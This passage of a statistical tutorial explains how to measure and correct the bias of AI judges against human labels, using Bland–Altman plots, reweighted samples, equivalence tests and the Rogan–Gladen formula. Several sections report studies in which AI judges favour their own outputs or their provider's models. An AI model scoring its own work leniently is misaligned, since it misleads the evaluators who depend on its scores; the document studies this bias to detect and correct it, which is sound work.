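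Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but avoids the extreme scores. The evidence is good at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 scored 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 as 0, but only 2% of those that deserved a 1 as 0, so it could tell them apart but its threshold for a 0 was too strict. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings people scored 5 and to 26 of those they scored 4. That looks more like an inability to distinguish the two groups, or unreliable human labels, than avoidance of the top score.

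Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised the share of correct 5s from 22% to 52%, but the share of correct 0s only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical vocabulary, in case it was making the model cautious, cut the share of correct 5s to 5%.

*MAGIC* (2025) found a narrow range in essay scoring too, with scores from Gemma 3 12B staying near the middle while human scores covered the full scale. A judge can instead use a wider range than people do. It then under-rates poor outputs and over-rates good ones, and these errors can also cancel.

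### The Bland–Altman plot

A graph of the individual differences shows these patterns. Medical researchers have long used such graphs to decide whether a new instrument can replace an old one. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986), the statisticians Bland and Altman call correlation misleading for this purpose and describe a graphical method instead.

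In a Bland–Altman plot, each item is a dot. Its horizontal position is the average of the judge's score and the human score, and its height is d, the judge's score minus the human score. A horizontal line marks the signed bias. Lines above and below it mark the limits of agreement:

limits of agreement = signed bias ± 1.96 × spread

If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of items fall between the limits. Tiwari's LLaMA-3-8B judge had a bias of +23 and a spread of about 24 on a scale from 0 to 100, so its limits are −24 and +70. When it gives a response 80, the human score could plausibly be anything from 10 to the top of the scale. The MAE of 27.7 sounds less alarming because it describes a typical error rather than how large an error can reasonably get. If the errors are normal and there is no bias, the limits are about ±2.5 times the MAE.

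The limits are less precise than the bias. Each has a standard error of about 1.7 × spread / √n, compared with spread / √n for the bias. With 100 items and a spread of 1, each limit is uncertain by about a third of a point in either direction.

#### Reading a slope

If the dots slope downwards from left to right, the judge over-rates poor outputs and under-rates good ones, which usually means that it uses a narrower range than people. An upward slope means a wider range. To see why, measure the judge's scores J and the human scores H from their own averages. The difference times the average is then

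(J − H) × (J + H) / 2 = (J² − H²) / 2

If each item's judge-minus-human difference is plotted against the mean of its two scores, the covariance is half the variance of the judge's scores minus half the variance of the human scores. The slope is therefore zero when the two variances are equal, however poorly the scores correlate.

Plotting d against only one of the two scores can suggest a difference in range that isn't real. Suppose judge and human scores are equally spread out and correlate at 0.8. Outputs that people score 3 points above average get judge scores only 2.4 points above average, so the judge seems to compress the scale. In the same data, outputs that the judge scores 3 points above average get human scores only 2.4 points above average, so people seem to compress it.

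This matters for a comparison by Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, rated from 1 to 5 how strongly a chatbot's answers were biased against users of a particular sex, race or religion. They compared its scores with those of 47 people. People gave higher scores than the judge where it scored low, and slightly lower scores where it scored high. Staab and colleagues conclude that human scores are more compressed, partly because people read summaries instead of the full answers.

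That may be right, but they grouped the items by the judge's score, which would make the human scores look compressed even if both ranges were equally wide. Comparing the standard deviations of the two sets of scores would be a fairer test. The clock-drawing result is more convincing. Among drawings that people scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 gave 48 fives and people gave 100, so it did use the top score less often.

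Noisy human labels can also create a slope, because rater error widens the range of human scores. If true scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a single rater's errors have a standard deviation of 1, even a perfect judge shows a slope of about −0.12. Averaging several raters per item reduces this effect.

#### When the limits mislead

The limits assume that the bias and the spread are the same all along the scale. If the dots slope, the judge's average error on poor outputs differs from its average error on good ones, and a single pair of horizontal lines fits neither. The dots also lie closer together near the ends of the scale, where the two scores have less room to differ. On a scale from 1 to 10, two scores that average 1.5 can't differ by more than 1. The limits are then too wide near the ends and may be too narrow in the middle.

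Skewed errors cause worse problems. The earlier judge, which was right on 80% of outputs and seven points too high on the rest, had a bias of 1.4 and a spread of 2.8, so its limits are −4.1 and +6.9. The lower limit suggests large under-ratings, but this judge never under-rates, and a fifth of the differences lie just above the upper limit. For errors like these, it's better to report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences, or to show the plot. The plot is useless for yes/no verdicts, because every difference is −1, 0 or +1.

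### Random, stratified and banded samples

The most direct way to estimate the judge's bias correctly is to label a random sample of the outputs it will score. The sample's bias and MAE then need no adjustment. The usual objection is that a random sample contains few rare events. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a sample of 400 will include only about 20 harmful ones.

An evaluator can instead take a stratified sample, which means dividing the outputs into groups and choosing how many to label from each. To estimate the bias across all outputs, the evaluator multiplies each group's mean d by that group's share of all outputs, then adds up the results. The same calculation with the absolute value of d gives the MAE. Without this weighting, the bias estimate reflects the mix of outputs in the validation set rather than the mix among all outputs.

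The standard errors below are for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, with 400 labels at 5% prevalence. The balanced sample has 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs, and its bias is reweighted to a known prevalence of 5%.

| Standard error, in points | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Specificity | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Signed bias | 1.8 | 2.4 |

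The balanced sample measures sensitivity much better but the signed bias worse. When harmful outputs are rare, almost all the bias comes from false alarms, so labels on harmless outputs are more useful for measuring it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests first labelling about ten items of each kind to estimate the judge's two error rates, then dividing the remaining labels to make the final estimate as precise as possible. Under its variance formula, about 96% of the labels here would go to harmless outputs, which is close to their share in a random sample.

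Evaluators rarely know which outputs are harmful before people label them, so they often stratify by the judge's verdict. Xu and colleagues did this, choosing an audit sample in which the judge had passed about half of the answers. People disagreed with 9.61% of its passes and 4.07% of its fails, which gives a bias of +2.9 points in the sample. If the judge passed only 20% of the answers in the full pool, and the audit sampled answers at random within each verdict, the reweighted bias would be 0.20 × 9.61 − 0.80 × 4.07, or −1.3 points.

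These disagreement rates apply only to the pool they came from. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, 86% of flagged outputs are harmful at 50% prevalence, but only 24% are harmful at 5% prevalence. An evaluator who moves to a pool with a different prevalence should instead carry over sensitivity and specificity, after checking that the new outputs are about as hard to judge as the old ones.

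#### The cost of reweighting

Reweighting can make an estimate much less precise. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave elsewhere. To choose judges, they had people label 425 responses and deliberately included many difficult ones, such as refusals and cases where two earlier judges disagreed. The sample included 80 of the 73,790 responses that both earlier judges had rated as clearly fine, and 33 of the 1,433 that were nearly impossible to score.

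Reweighting lowered Llama-3.1-70B's kappa with the human labels from 0.740 to 0.585, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 0.624 to 0.525. This is surprising, because reweighting gives more influence to easy cases. But the comparison used only about 185 labelled items, and the weights made them only as precise as about 35 equally weighted items. A few heavily weighted mistakes could have lowered the result for every judge, since all the judges scored the same responses.

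The weights also changed the ranking. GPT-4.1 led GPT-4o by 0.678 to 0.628 before reweighting and trailed it by 0.568 to 0.620 afterwards. The confidence intervals were two to three times as wide after reweighting and overlapped for every candidate, so Domingues and colleagues chose their judges using the unweighted figures. Those figures are reasonable for picking between judges, because difficult cases show how they differ, but they would be a poor estimate of how often a judge is wrong in normal use.

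Even the reweighted figures don't describe all the responses, because about a quarter of the pool belonged to a leftover group with no labels, which weighting can't make up for. Similarly, an evaluator who labels only the outputs a judge flagged can't find out how many harmful ones the judge missed. Every kind of output needs some chance of being selected, and limiting how much the sampling rates differ keeps the effective sample size from shrinking too far.

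#### Results by score band

Reporting the bias separately for low, middle and high human scores lets readers weight each band to match their own outputs. It would also have revealed the errors that cancelled out in the StrongREJECT evaluators. A sample with equal numbers of outputs at each score suits this purpose well, but its overall averages don't apply to ordinary use.

The clock drawings show how far off those averages can be. Zhang and colleagues also turned the scores into a yes/no screening test, in which 3 or below suggests impairment. GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.81. Two thirds of the drawings in their balanced set scored 3 or below, and GPT-5's bias on that set was only −1.6 percentage points (recomputed). If 10% of the drawings in a screening programme deserved such scores, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a bias of about +16 percentage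 points.

Each band needs enough items to estimate its bias precisely. With 20 items and a spread of 1, the standard error of that estimate is 0.22. Rater error also distorts the end bands, because some items are there only because a rater scored them too high or too low. If each item has two independent ratings, the evaluator can use one to assign the band and the other to calculate d. The error that put an item in a band then doesn't affect d.

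## Estimating the bias for each target model

A judge's bias can differ between target models as well as between score bands, and anyone who uses the judge to rank models needs to know by how much. The judge's average score for a target model is the human average plus the signed bias on that target's outputs. Subtracting one target's average from another's gives

judge's gap = human gap + (bias on the first target − bias on the second)

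A bias that is the same for all target models cancels out when the models are compared. If a judge scores every output half a point too high, each model's average is also half a point too high, but the differences between models are correct. When the biases differ, the judge reverses the order of two models if it favours the weaker one by more than the gap between their human scores. Biases can differ even if the judge applies one standard to every output, for example because one target produces harmful outputs more often than another.

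### Four target models and two judges

Suppose people and two judges score equal numbers of outputs from four target models. The figures are invented.

| Target model | Human average | Judge A's bias | Judge A's average | Judge B's bias | Judge B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| X | 2.2 | +0.1 | 2.3 | +0.5 | 2.7 |
| Y | 2.4 | −0.1 | 2.3 | +0.5 | 2.9 |
| Z | 2.6 | −0.5 | 2.1 | +0.5 | 3.1 |
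| All outputs | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 | +0.5 | 2.8 |

Judge A has a pooled bias of 0 and an MAE of 0.6. Judge B does worse on both measures, with a pooled bias of +0.5 and an MAE of 0.7, but it ranks the four models correctly and gets every gap between them right. Judge A ranks the worst model first and the best model last, and it ties the other two.

Judge A also has the lower mean absolute bias across the four targets, at 0.3 compared with 0.5 for judge B. But this measures how far the biases are from zero, while a ranking depends on how far they are from each other. The standard deviation of the four biases measures that spread, and it is 0.36 for judge A and 0 for judge B.

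### Measuring unequal treatment

The simplest summary is the range, which is the largest per-target bias minus the smallest. It is 1.0 for judge A and 0 for judge B. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) propose this measure in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, where they compare an uneven metric to a measuring stick that changes length depending on the object.

They studied machine translation metrics, which use a different scale from human raters. To put both on one scale, they pooled the translations from all systems and fitted a curve that converts each metric score into the average human score for translations with that metric score. A system's bias is then its average converted score minus its average human score.

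They applied this to XCOMET's scores for 15 systems that translate Chinese into English. XCOMET was the metric that agreed best with people in a 2023 competition. Its biases ran from −0.82 to +2.00, a range of 2.82, compared with 4.47 for the human averages. People rated the best system, Lan-BridgeMT, 0.21 points above the runner-up, GPT4-5shot. XCOMET under-rated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.82 and GPT4-5shot by 0.49. The difference of 0.33 is larger than the human gap, so the two systems swapped places. Another system, ONLINE-A, had a bias of only −0.03 but fell from sixth place to eighth because XCOMET over-rated the two systems just behind it.

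The range of 2.82 probably overstates how unequally XCOMET treats the systems, because the fitted curve pulls noisy scores towards the overall average. A metric that added the same kind of random noise to every translation's human score would treat all systems alike, but it would appear to over-rate weak systems and under-rate strong ones. If that metric correlated with human ratings at 0.65, as XCOMET does, this effect alone would produce a range of about (1 − 0.65²) × 4.47, or 2.6. The changes in rank are better evidence of unequal treatment, because they also appear in XCOMET's raw averages. A judge that uses the same scale as people needs no curve, so its range can be calculated directly from the signed biases.

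#### The Favi-Score for pairwise judges

Some judges choose the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. For these, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024) had introduced an earlier measure in *Favi-Score*. Count how often each system wins, and call wins minus losses the margin. Then

Favi-Score = (first system's margin according to the judge − its margin according to people) / number of disagreements

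The Favi-Score runs from −2 to +2, and a positive score means that the judge favours the first system. In one of the paper's examples, people compare two systems 1,000 times. They prefer the first system 600 times and the second 300 times, and call the rest ties, so the margin is 300. The judge prefers the first system 470 times and the second 220 times, for a margin of 250. It disagrees with people on 480 comparisons, almost half of the total. Dividing the difference in margins, −50, by 480 gives a Favi-Score of −0.10, so the judge only slightly favours the second system.

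A score of zero means that the judge's margin equals the human one, so the same system wins. Von Däniken and colleagues add that a low score tends to preserve the ranking whatever the judge's accuracy. A low score is less reassuring for close comparisons, because the score is divided by the number of disagreements and so doesn't show their total effect. The judge in the example still takes five percentage points off the first system's margin, enough to reverse any smaller lead. A judge that erred once in 1,000 comparisons would have a score of at least 1 in absolute value, yet it would change the margin by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the Favi-Score by the share of disagreements recovers the total effect, which is the signed bias when a win counts as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

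The score is a useful diagnostic because accuracy doesn't reveal favouritism. Across pairs of systems in translation, summarisation and chat, the size of the score had a rank correlation of only −0.01 with the share of comparisons a metric got right. The score can also reveal a bias that doesn't affect the ranking. The translation metric COMET-22 was strongly biased against a system called M2M100, but people also ranked M2M100 last, so the bias didn't change its rank.

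### How many items each target needs

The standard error of a target's bias is spread / √n, as for any signed bias, where the spread and the number of items n come from that target alone. With a spread of 1, a 95% interval of ±0.1 needs (1.96 / 0.1)², or about 384, items per target.

Comparing two targets takes more items per target than estimating one target's bias, because both bias estimates are uncertain. If the two targets' outputs are independent samples of equal size, the standard error of the difference is spread × √(2/n), and estimating the difference to within ±0.1 takes about 768 items per target.

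| Items per target | 95% interval, one bias | 95% interval, difference between two | Mean absolute bias of an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.39 | ±0.55 | 0.16 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±0.28 | 0.08 |
| 384 | ±0.10 | ±0.14 | 0.04 |
| 768 | ±0.07 | ±0.10 | 0.03 |

Evaluators need fewer labels if they give every target the same prompts. A judge that misreads a prompt will often score both targets' answers too high or both too low, and subtracting one target's d from the other's, prompt by prompt, cancels that shared error. If the two targets' d values have correlation r, the standard error of the difference in bias is spread × √(2(1 − r)/n). With r = 0.5, 384 prompts are enough for ±0.1.

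For the MAE, a bootstrap is the easiest way to get an interval. It repeatedly draws n rows at random, with replacement, from the target's n rows and computes the MAE of each sample. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these MAEs form a 95% interval. The same procedure works for the range of the biases, a rank, or anything else that lacks a simple formula.

When target models share prompts, the bootstrap should draw prompts instead of rows and keep all the outputs for each prompt drawn. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), five models answer the same medical exam questions. The bootstrap for judge agreement draws questions and keeps all five answers to each.

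Treating such rows as independent makes the interval for the difference between two targets too wide and the interval for the pooled bias too narrow. With five targets and r = 0.5, the correct interval for the pooled bias is 1.7 times as wide as the one that assumes independence.

### A bias that isn't significant may still be there

With 25 items and a spread of 1, an evaluator who tests for bias at the usual 5% level will miss a true bias of 0.3 about two times in three, so a result of "no significant bias" may only mean that the sample was small.

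Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) report a borderline case in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a study of how expectations shape people's opinions of a chatbot. Each of 162 participants completed three tasks with one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. GPT-5 scored their submissions from 1 to 5. Three people also scored 54 submissions per task without knowing which model had helped.

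| Family | GPT-5's average | Human average | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

The two biases differ by 0.18 points, with a p-value of 0.07. If GPT-5 had the same bias on both families, chance would produce a difference at least this large 7% of the time. Morabito and colleagues correctly say that the difference isn't significant, but the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.10 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to +0.37 (recomputed). That interval barely includes zero and extends to a large difference. People scored the GPT submissions 0.12 points higher than the other family's, and GPT-5 scored them 0.29 points higher.

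This has little effect on the study's own conclusions, which concern the capability of each model and the description participants read. Both families had the same number of participants in every condition, so an offset between families cancels out. Adding a term for family to the regression also left the results essentially unchanged. However, the offset would not cancel out if someone used the same scores to compare GPT with Claude.

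#### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no important bias.

1. Before looking at the data, choose a margin, which is the largest bias that wouldn't matter. For a ranking, it should apply to the difference between two biases and be smaller than the human gaps the judge has to detect.
2. Test whether the bias is below the upper margin, and separately whether it is above the lower one, each at the 5% level.
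3. If both tests succeed, the bias is small enough to ignore. This happens exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin.

For the gap between GPT and Claude, the 90% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.34, so the judge would fail with any margin below 0.34. A margin of 0.34 is almost three times the gap between the families in the human labels.

These tests need a lot of data. With a spread of 1 and a margin of 0.1, an unbiased judge needs about 860 items to have an 80% chance of passing. For the difference between two independent samples, the same chance of passing requires about 1,700 items per target.

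*Skewed Score* (2025), by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a Bayesian version. The evaluator defines a "region of practical equivalence" around zero and checks whether the 95% credible interval, the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, fits inside it. The paper mentions a common default of ±0.1 standard deviations, which may be too generous for comparing models. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, this default allows a bias of 0.2 points, enough to reverse a 0.1-point gap between two models' human scores.

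Overlapping intervals don't establish equivalence either. Philipp and colleagues make this point about their best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, whose agreement with a panel of physicians (kappa 0.694) was close to a single physician's (0.709).

### Chance makes a judge look uneven

Sampling error pushes some per-target biases up and others down, so it averages out of the pooled bias but not out of the mean absolute bias, which ignores sign. With 25 items per target and a standard deviation of 1 in the differences between the judge's scores and the human labels, each bias has a standard error of 0.2. An unbiased judge would then show a mean absolute bias of about 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), which a reader could easily mistake for real favouritism.

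The range is inflated even more, and the inflation grows with the number of targets. With 25 items per target, an unbiased judge shows an average range of about 0.4 across four targets and 0.6 across ten. To check whether the differences they found were real, von Däniken and colleagues also split the ratings of a single translation system into parts and measured the deviations within them.

Squared biases are easier to correct for sampling error than absolute biases, because sampling error raises their average by a known amount, the squared standard error. Suppose ten targets have 25 items each, the standard error of each estimated bias is 0.2, and the squared estimates average 0.08. Subtracting 0.2² = 0.04 leaves 0.04, so the typical true bias is about √0.04 = 0.2 in size. If the subtraction leaves nothing, the data contain no sign that the judge is biased on any target.

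Testing each target separately can produce false alarms. With 20 targets and an unbiased judge, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent. Comparing targets in pairs increases the number of tests further, since ten targets form 45 pairs. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. For 20 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0025. Such a strict threshold makes real biases harder to detect, so an evaluator can't ignore a bias just because it fails the test.

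### Partial pooling

Partial pooling deals with the same problem by adjusting the estimates themselves. Each target's bias moves part of the way towards the average over all targets, and it moves further when there is less data behind it:

adjusted bias = average bias + w × (target's own bias − average bias)

w = variance of true biases / (variance of true biases + squared standard error)

Suppose the judge over-rates the average target by 0.1, true biases vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one target has a measured bias of +0.4. With 25 items, w is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, and the adjusted bias is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.16. With 400 items, w is 0.8 and the adjusted bias is +0.34. The 25-item estimate moves closer to the average because an extreme result from a small sample is mostly due to chance.

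The evaluator has to estimate the variance of the true biases, by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the observed biases. With only three or four targets, this estimate is very rough. Partial pooling also assumes that nothing is known in advance about which targets the judge favours. If one target is the judge's own model, the formula may shrink a real preference along with the noise. It's safer to keep that target out of the pool and estimate its bias separately.

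Dubois and colleagues apply partial pooling to the graders instead of the targets. When several people each grade some of the responses, their model estimates each grader's leniency, drawing the estimates for people towards the average for people and the estimates for AI judges towards the average for AI judges. An evaluator can pool graders and targets in the same model.

### One regression for leniency, quality and favouritism

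The framework in *Skewed Score* is a regression that explains each score by who gave it and which model wrote the output:

score = overall level + grader + target model + grader–target combination

The grader term measures a grader's leniency towards all targets, and the target term measures a target's quality. The last term measures per-target bias, which is how much more leniently a particular grader scores a particular target than the other two terms predict. Because scores are whole numbers with a limited range, the regression uses a hidden continuous scale and estimates the cut-off points between adjacent scores, such as 6 and 7.

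Dubois and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated data. A researcher called Florence has two models, A and B, answer open-ended questions and grades their answers from 1 to 10. Two AI judges, one from each model's family, grade the same answers. The regression finds that both judges are stricter than Florence and that model A is better than model B. It also gives the judge from family A a positive term for model A and the judge from family B a negative one. Dubois and colleagues interpret this as potential self-preference, but add that some of the intervals overlap and that Florence would need more data to be sure.

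Florence should look at how much judge A prefers model A to model B, minus how much she does. The individual regression terms are less reliable. The regression has separate terms for graders and targets as well as a free term for every combination, so the data alone can't determine how to divide an effect among them, and the split depends partly on the evaluator's starting assumptions. It's also better to compute an interval for this difference directly than to check whether two intervals overlap.

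A further simulation shows why an agreement statistic is a poor guide to rankings. Florence and the AI judges had a Krippendorff's alpha below zero, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance. Alpha rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's overall leniency. Most of the disagreement was therefore an offset in leniency, which does not distort comparisons between targets.

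The main drawback is that the terms are in log-odds, not points, so the evaluator has to simulate scores from the fitted regression to compare a bias with a human gap. A constant shift on the hidden scale also moves scores less near the ends of the rating scale. A judge with no favouritism in the regression can therefore still have a smaller bias, in points, on a very strong target.

### Separating self-preference from quality

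A judge may give its own outputs the highest scores because they are the best. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four families of open-weight models. They found that a common measure of how much judges favour a family correlated at 0.95 with the quality of that family's outputs, so it was mostly measuring quality.

Human labels solve this, provided they cover other models' outputs as well as the judge's own. The figures here are invented.

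| | Judge's own outputs | Other models' outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 8.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Human average | 7.4 | 6.8 | +0.6 |
| Signed bias | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

The judge scores its own outputs 1.0 points higher than other models' outputs, but people score them 0.6 points higher, so 0.4 points are self-preference. Comparing the judge's scores with human scores on its own outputs alone would give 0.6, which includes the 0.2 points that this judge adds to every model's scores.

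Several published methods make only part of this comparison. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts trusted "gold" judgments from the scores a judge gives its own responses. This removes the effect of response quality, but if the judge scores outputs one at a time, its general leniency remains. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of judges from other families on the same answers. Four of the five judges accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than the outside judges did, and the fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own 4 points less often. A judge that accepts its own answers more often could be lenient with every model rather than favouring itself. Physicians had labelled nearly all of the study's 19,000 answers, so the full comparison was possible.

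#### A regression on human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimate self-preference while also allowing for judges that use a narrower or wider range than people:

judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + error

The self-preference term applies only to the judge's own outputs, and the family term only to outputs of related models. Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged each other's answers, and three trained raters scored every answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models. These effects were small, but the gaps between models were also small. Self-preference was about as large as the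 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about 0.02 on scores that mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.

The slope makes the method sensitive to noise in the human scores. Suppose a fair judge's own outputs are 0.4 points better than the others, and half of the variance in the human scores within each group is rater error. The regression then estimates a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, so it attributes only 0.2 of the 0.4 points to quality and the other 0.2 to self-preference. The simple difference between the two signed biases would correctly be zero. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that rater variability can inflate their estimates, and their raters had an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28. Replacing the human scores with scores from models in other families gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. An evaluator with enough data should compute both the regression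 estimate and the simple difference, since the simple difference is wrong when the judge's scores span a different range from people's.

#### Favouring a provider

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) made the full comparison for pairwise judges. Han and Kim took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses, and had five judges decide them. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The table shows the judge's score minus the human score for three of the five providers whose models were compared.

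| Judge (provider) | Anthropic models | Google models | OpenAI models | Own provider minus the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 | +0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 | +0.129 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.136 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.039 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 | +0.193 |

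In a pairwise comparison, a judge that over-rates one model under-rates the other by the same amount. Its biases therefore cancel when summed over all the models, so only the bias for each target model is informative.

Three of the five judges favour their own provider's models, and Flash-Lite appears to do so most. But Haiku, an Anthropic model, favours Google's models by nearly as much as Flash-Lite does, so much of Flash-Lite's apparent bias towards its own provider may be a preference that the two judges share and the voters don't. The four judges from other providers have an average bias of about +0.05 towards Google's models, which leaves roughly 0.11 that is specific to Flash-Lite. Awuni and colleagues include this adjustment in their corrected measure, which compares different judges on outputs from the same model family. All four of their families still favoured their own outputs,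 by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

The size of these biases doesn't predict how well a judge ranks the models. Haiku and Flash-Lite have large biases, but each ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of models differently from the voters (recomputed from the rank correlations). The voters put four Google and OpenAI models at the top and three Anthropic models at the bottom, so judges that favour Google and OpenAI exaggerate the real gaps without reversing them. GPT-6 Luna favours the models at the bottom and ordered 15 pairs differently from the voters. Opus and Sonnet, which also favour Anthropic, ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh.

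Han and Kim stress that their human reference is one user's vote per comparison, which reflects taste rather than correctness. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain part of its poor agreement with the voters.

#### Without human labels

Some researchers use other models instead of people to estimate the bias. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and three different models came first depending on the judge. A Qwen model tied for first when it judged itself, but the full panel ranked it last. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) uses scores from benchmark judges to find responses of equal quality, then checks whether a judge still picks its own. The scoring cost $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human labels.

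These methods can show that one judge differs from the rest, but they can't detect a preference that all the judges share. For example, all five of Han and Kim's judges rated Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than the voters did.

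## Correcting a judge's scores for its bias

An evaluator can use human scores for a sample of outputs to remove most of a judge's bias from an average. Every correction starts from a calibration set, the outputs that both people and the judge have scored. Each correction also assumes that something about the judge stays the same on the outputs that only the judge scores, and it fails when that assumption is wrong.

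### Subtracting the average difference

The simplest correction is to subtract the signed bias from every judge score. In the six-item validation set, this lowers both target models' scores by the same half point, so model A still wrongly ranks above model B.

Subtracting each target's own bias fixes this. The judge over-rated A by 2 points and under-rated B by 1, so A's scores fall by 2 and B's rise by 1. Their averages then match the human ones, 5.3 and 5.7, and the MAE drops from 1.5 to 0.67. These results overstate how well the correction works, because the same six items were used to estimate the bias and to test the correction. On new outputs, the corrected average is off by the error in the estimated bias, and three items per target give a very poor estimate.

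A corrected score can fall outside the scale. If the judge gives one of B's outputs a 10, the correction makes it 11. Lowering it to 10 before averaging would restore part of the bias, so it's better to leave it at 11 and report only the average.

Subtracting the bias assumes that the average difference is the same on the new outputs, which is often untrue when the mix of outputs changes. The yes/no judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 has a bias of +2.5 points on a balanced calibration set. If 20% of the outputs in use are harmful, the judge labels 30% as harmful, and subtracting 2.5 points leaves 27.5%.

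### Correcting a yes/no rate

A yes/no judge allows a correction that still works when prevalence changes. The judge's reported rate consists of the harmful outputs it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

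For the same judge and a reported rate of 30%, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set as in the outputs being scored, but the calibration set can have any prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares the formula with four alternatives in a simulation where the true rate is 50% among the outputs being scored and ranges from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Only this formula stays unbiased across that range. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) supports this result even though it proposes a different correction. In its own test, the formula's bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the proposed method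 was off by 14 points in one direction or the other at the ends of the range.

When the judge's sensitivity and specificity vary with something the evaluator can measure, such as output length, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating them separately for short and long outputs, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the reported rate. A one-point error becomes 1.3 points with a J of 0.75 and 5 points with a J of 0.2. The formula can even give an impossible negative rate. If this judge reported 10%, less than its 15% false alarm rate, the corrected rate would be −7%. The usual practice is to report zero, but a negative result can also mean that the specificity estimate is wrong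 for these outputs.

On real data, the formula removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tests it on Chatbot Arena votes for six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It uses a random 10% of the labelled comparisons for calibration, estimates each model's win rate on the rest, and repeats this 100 times. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

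#### Rating scales

The same method works for rating scales, but with more than two error rates. The evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each score to outputs that people gave a 1, a 2 and so on, then uses these rates to estimate the human scores from the judge's. A six-point scale has 30 such rates to estimate, so rare scores need many labels or have to be merged with neighbouring scores.

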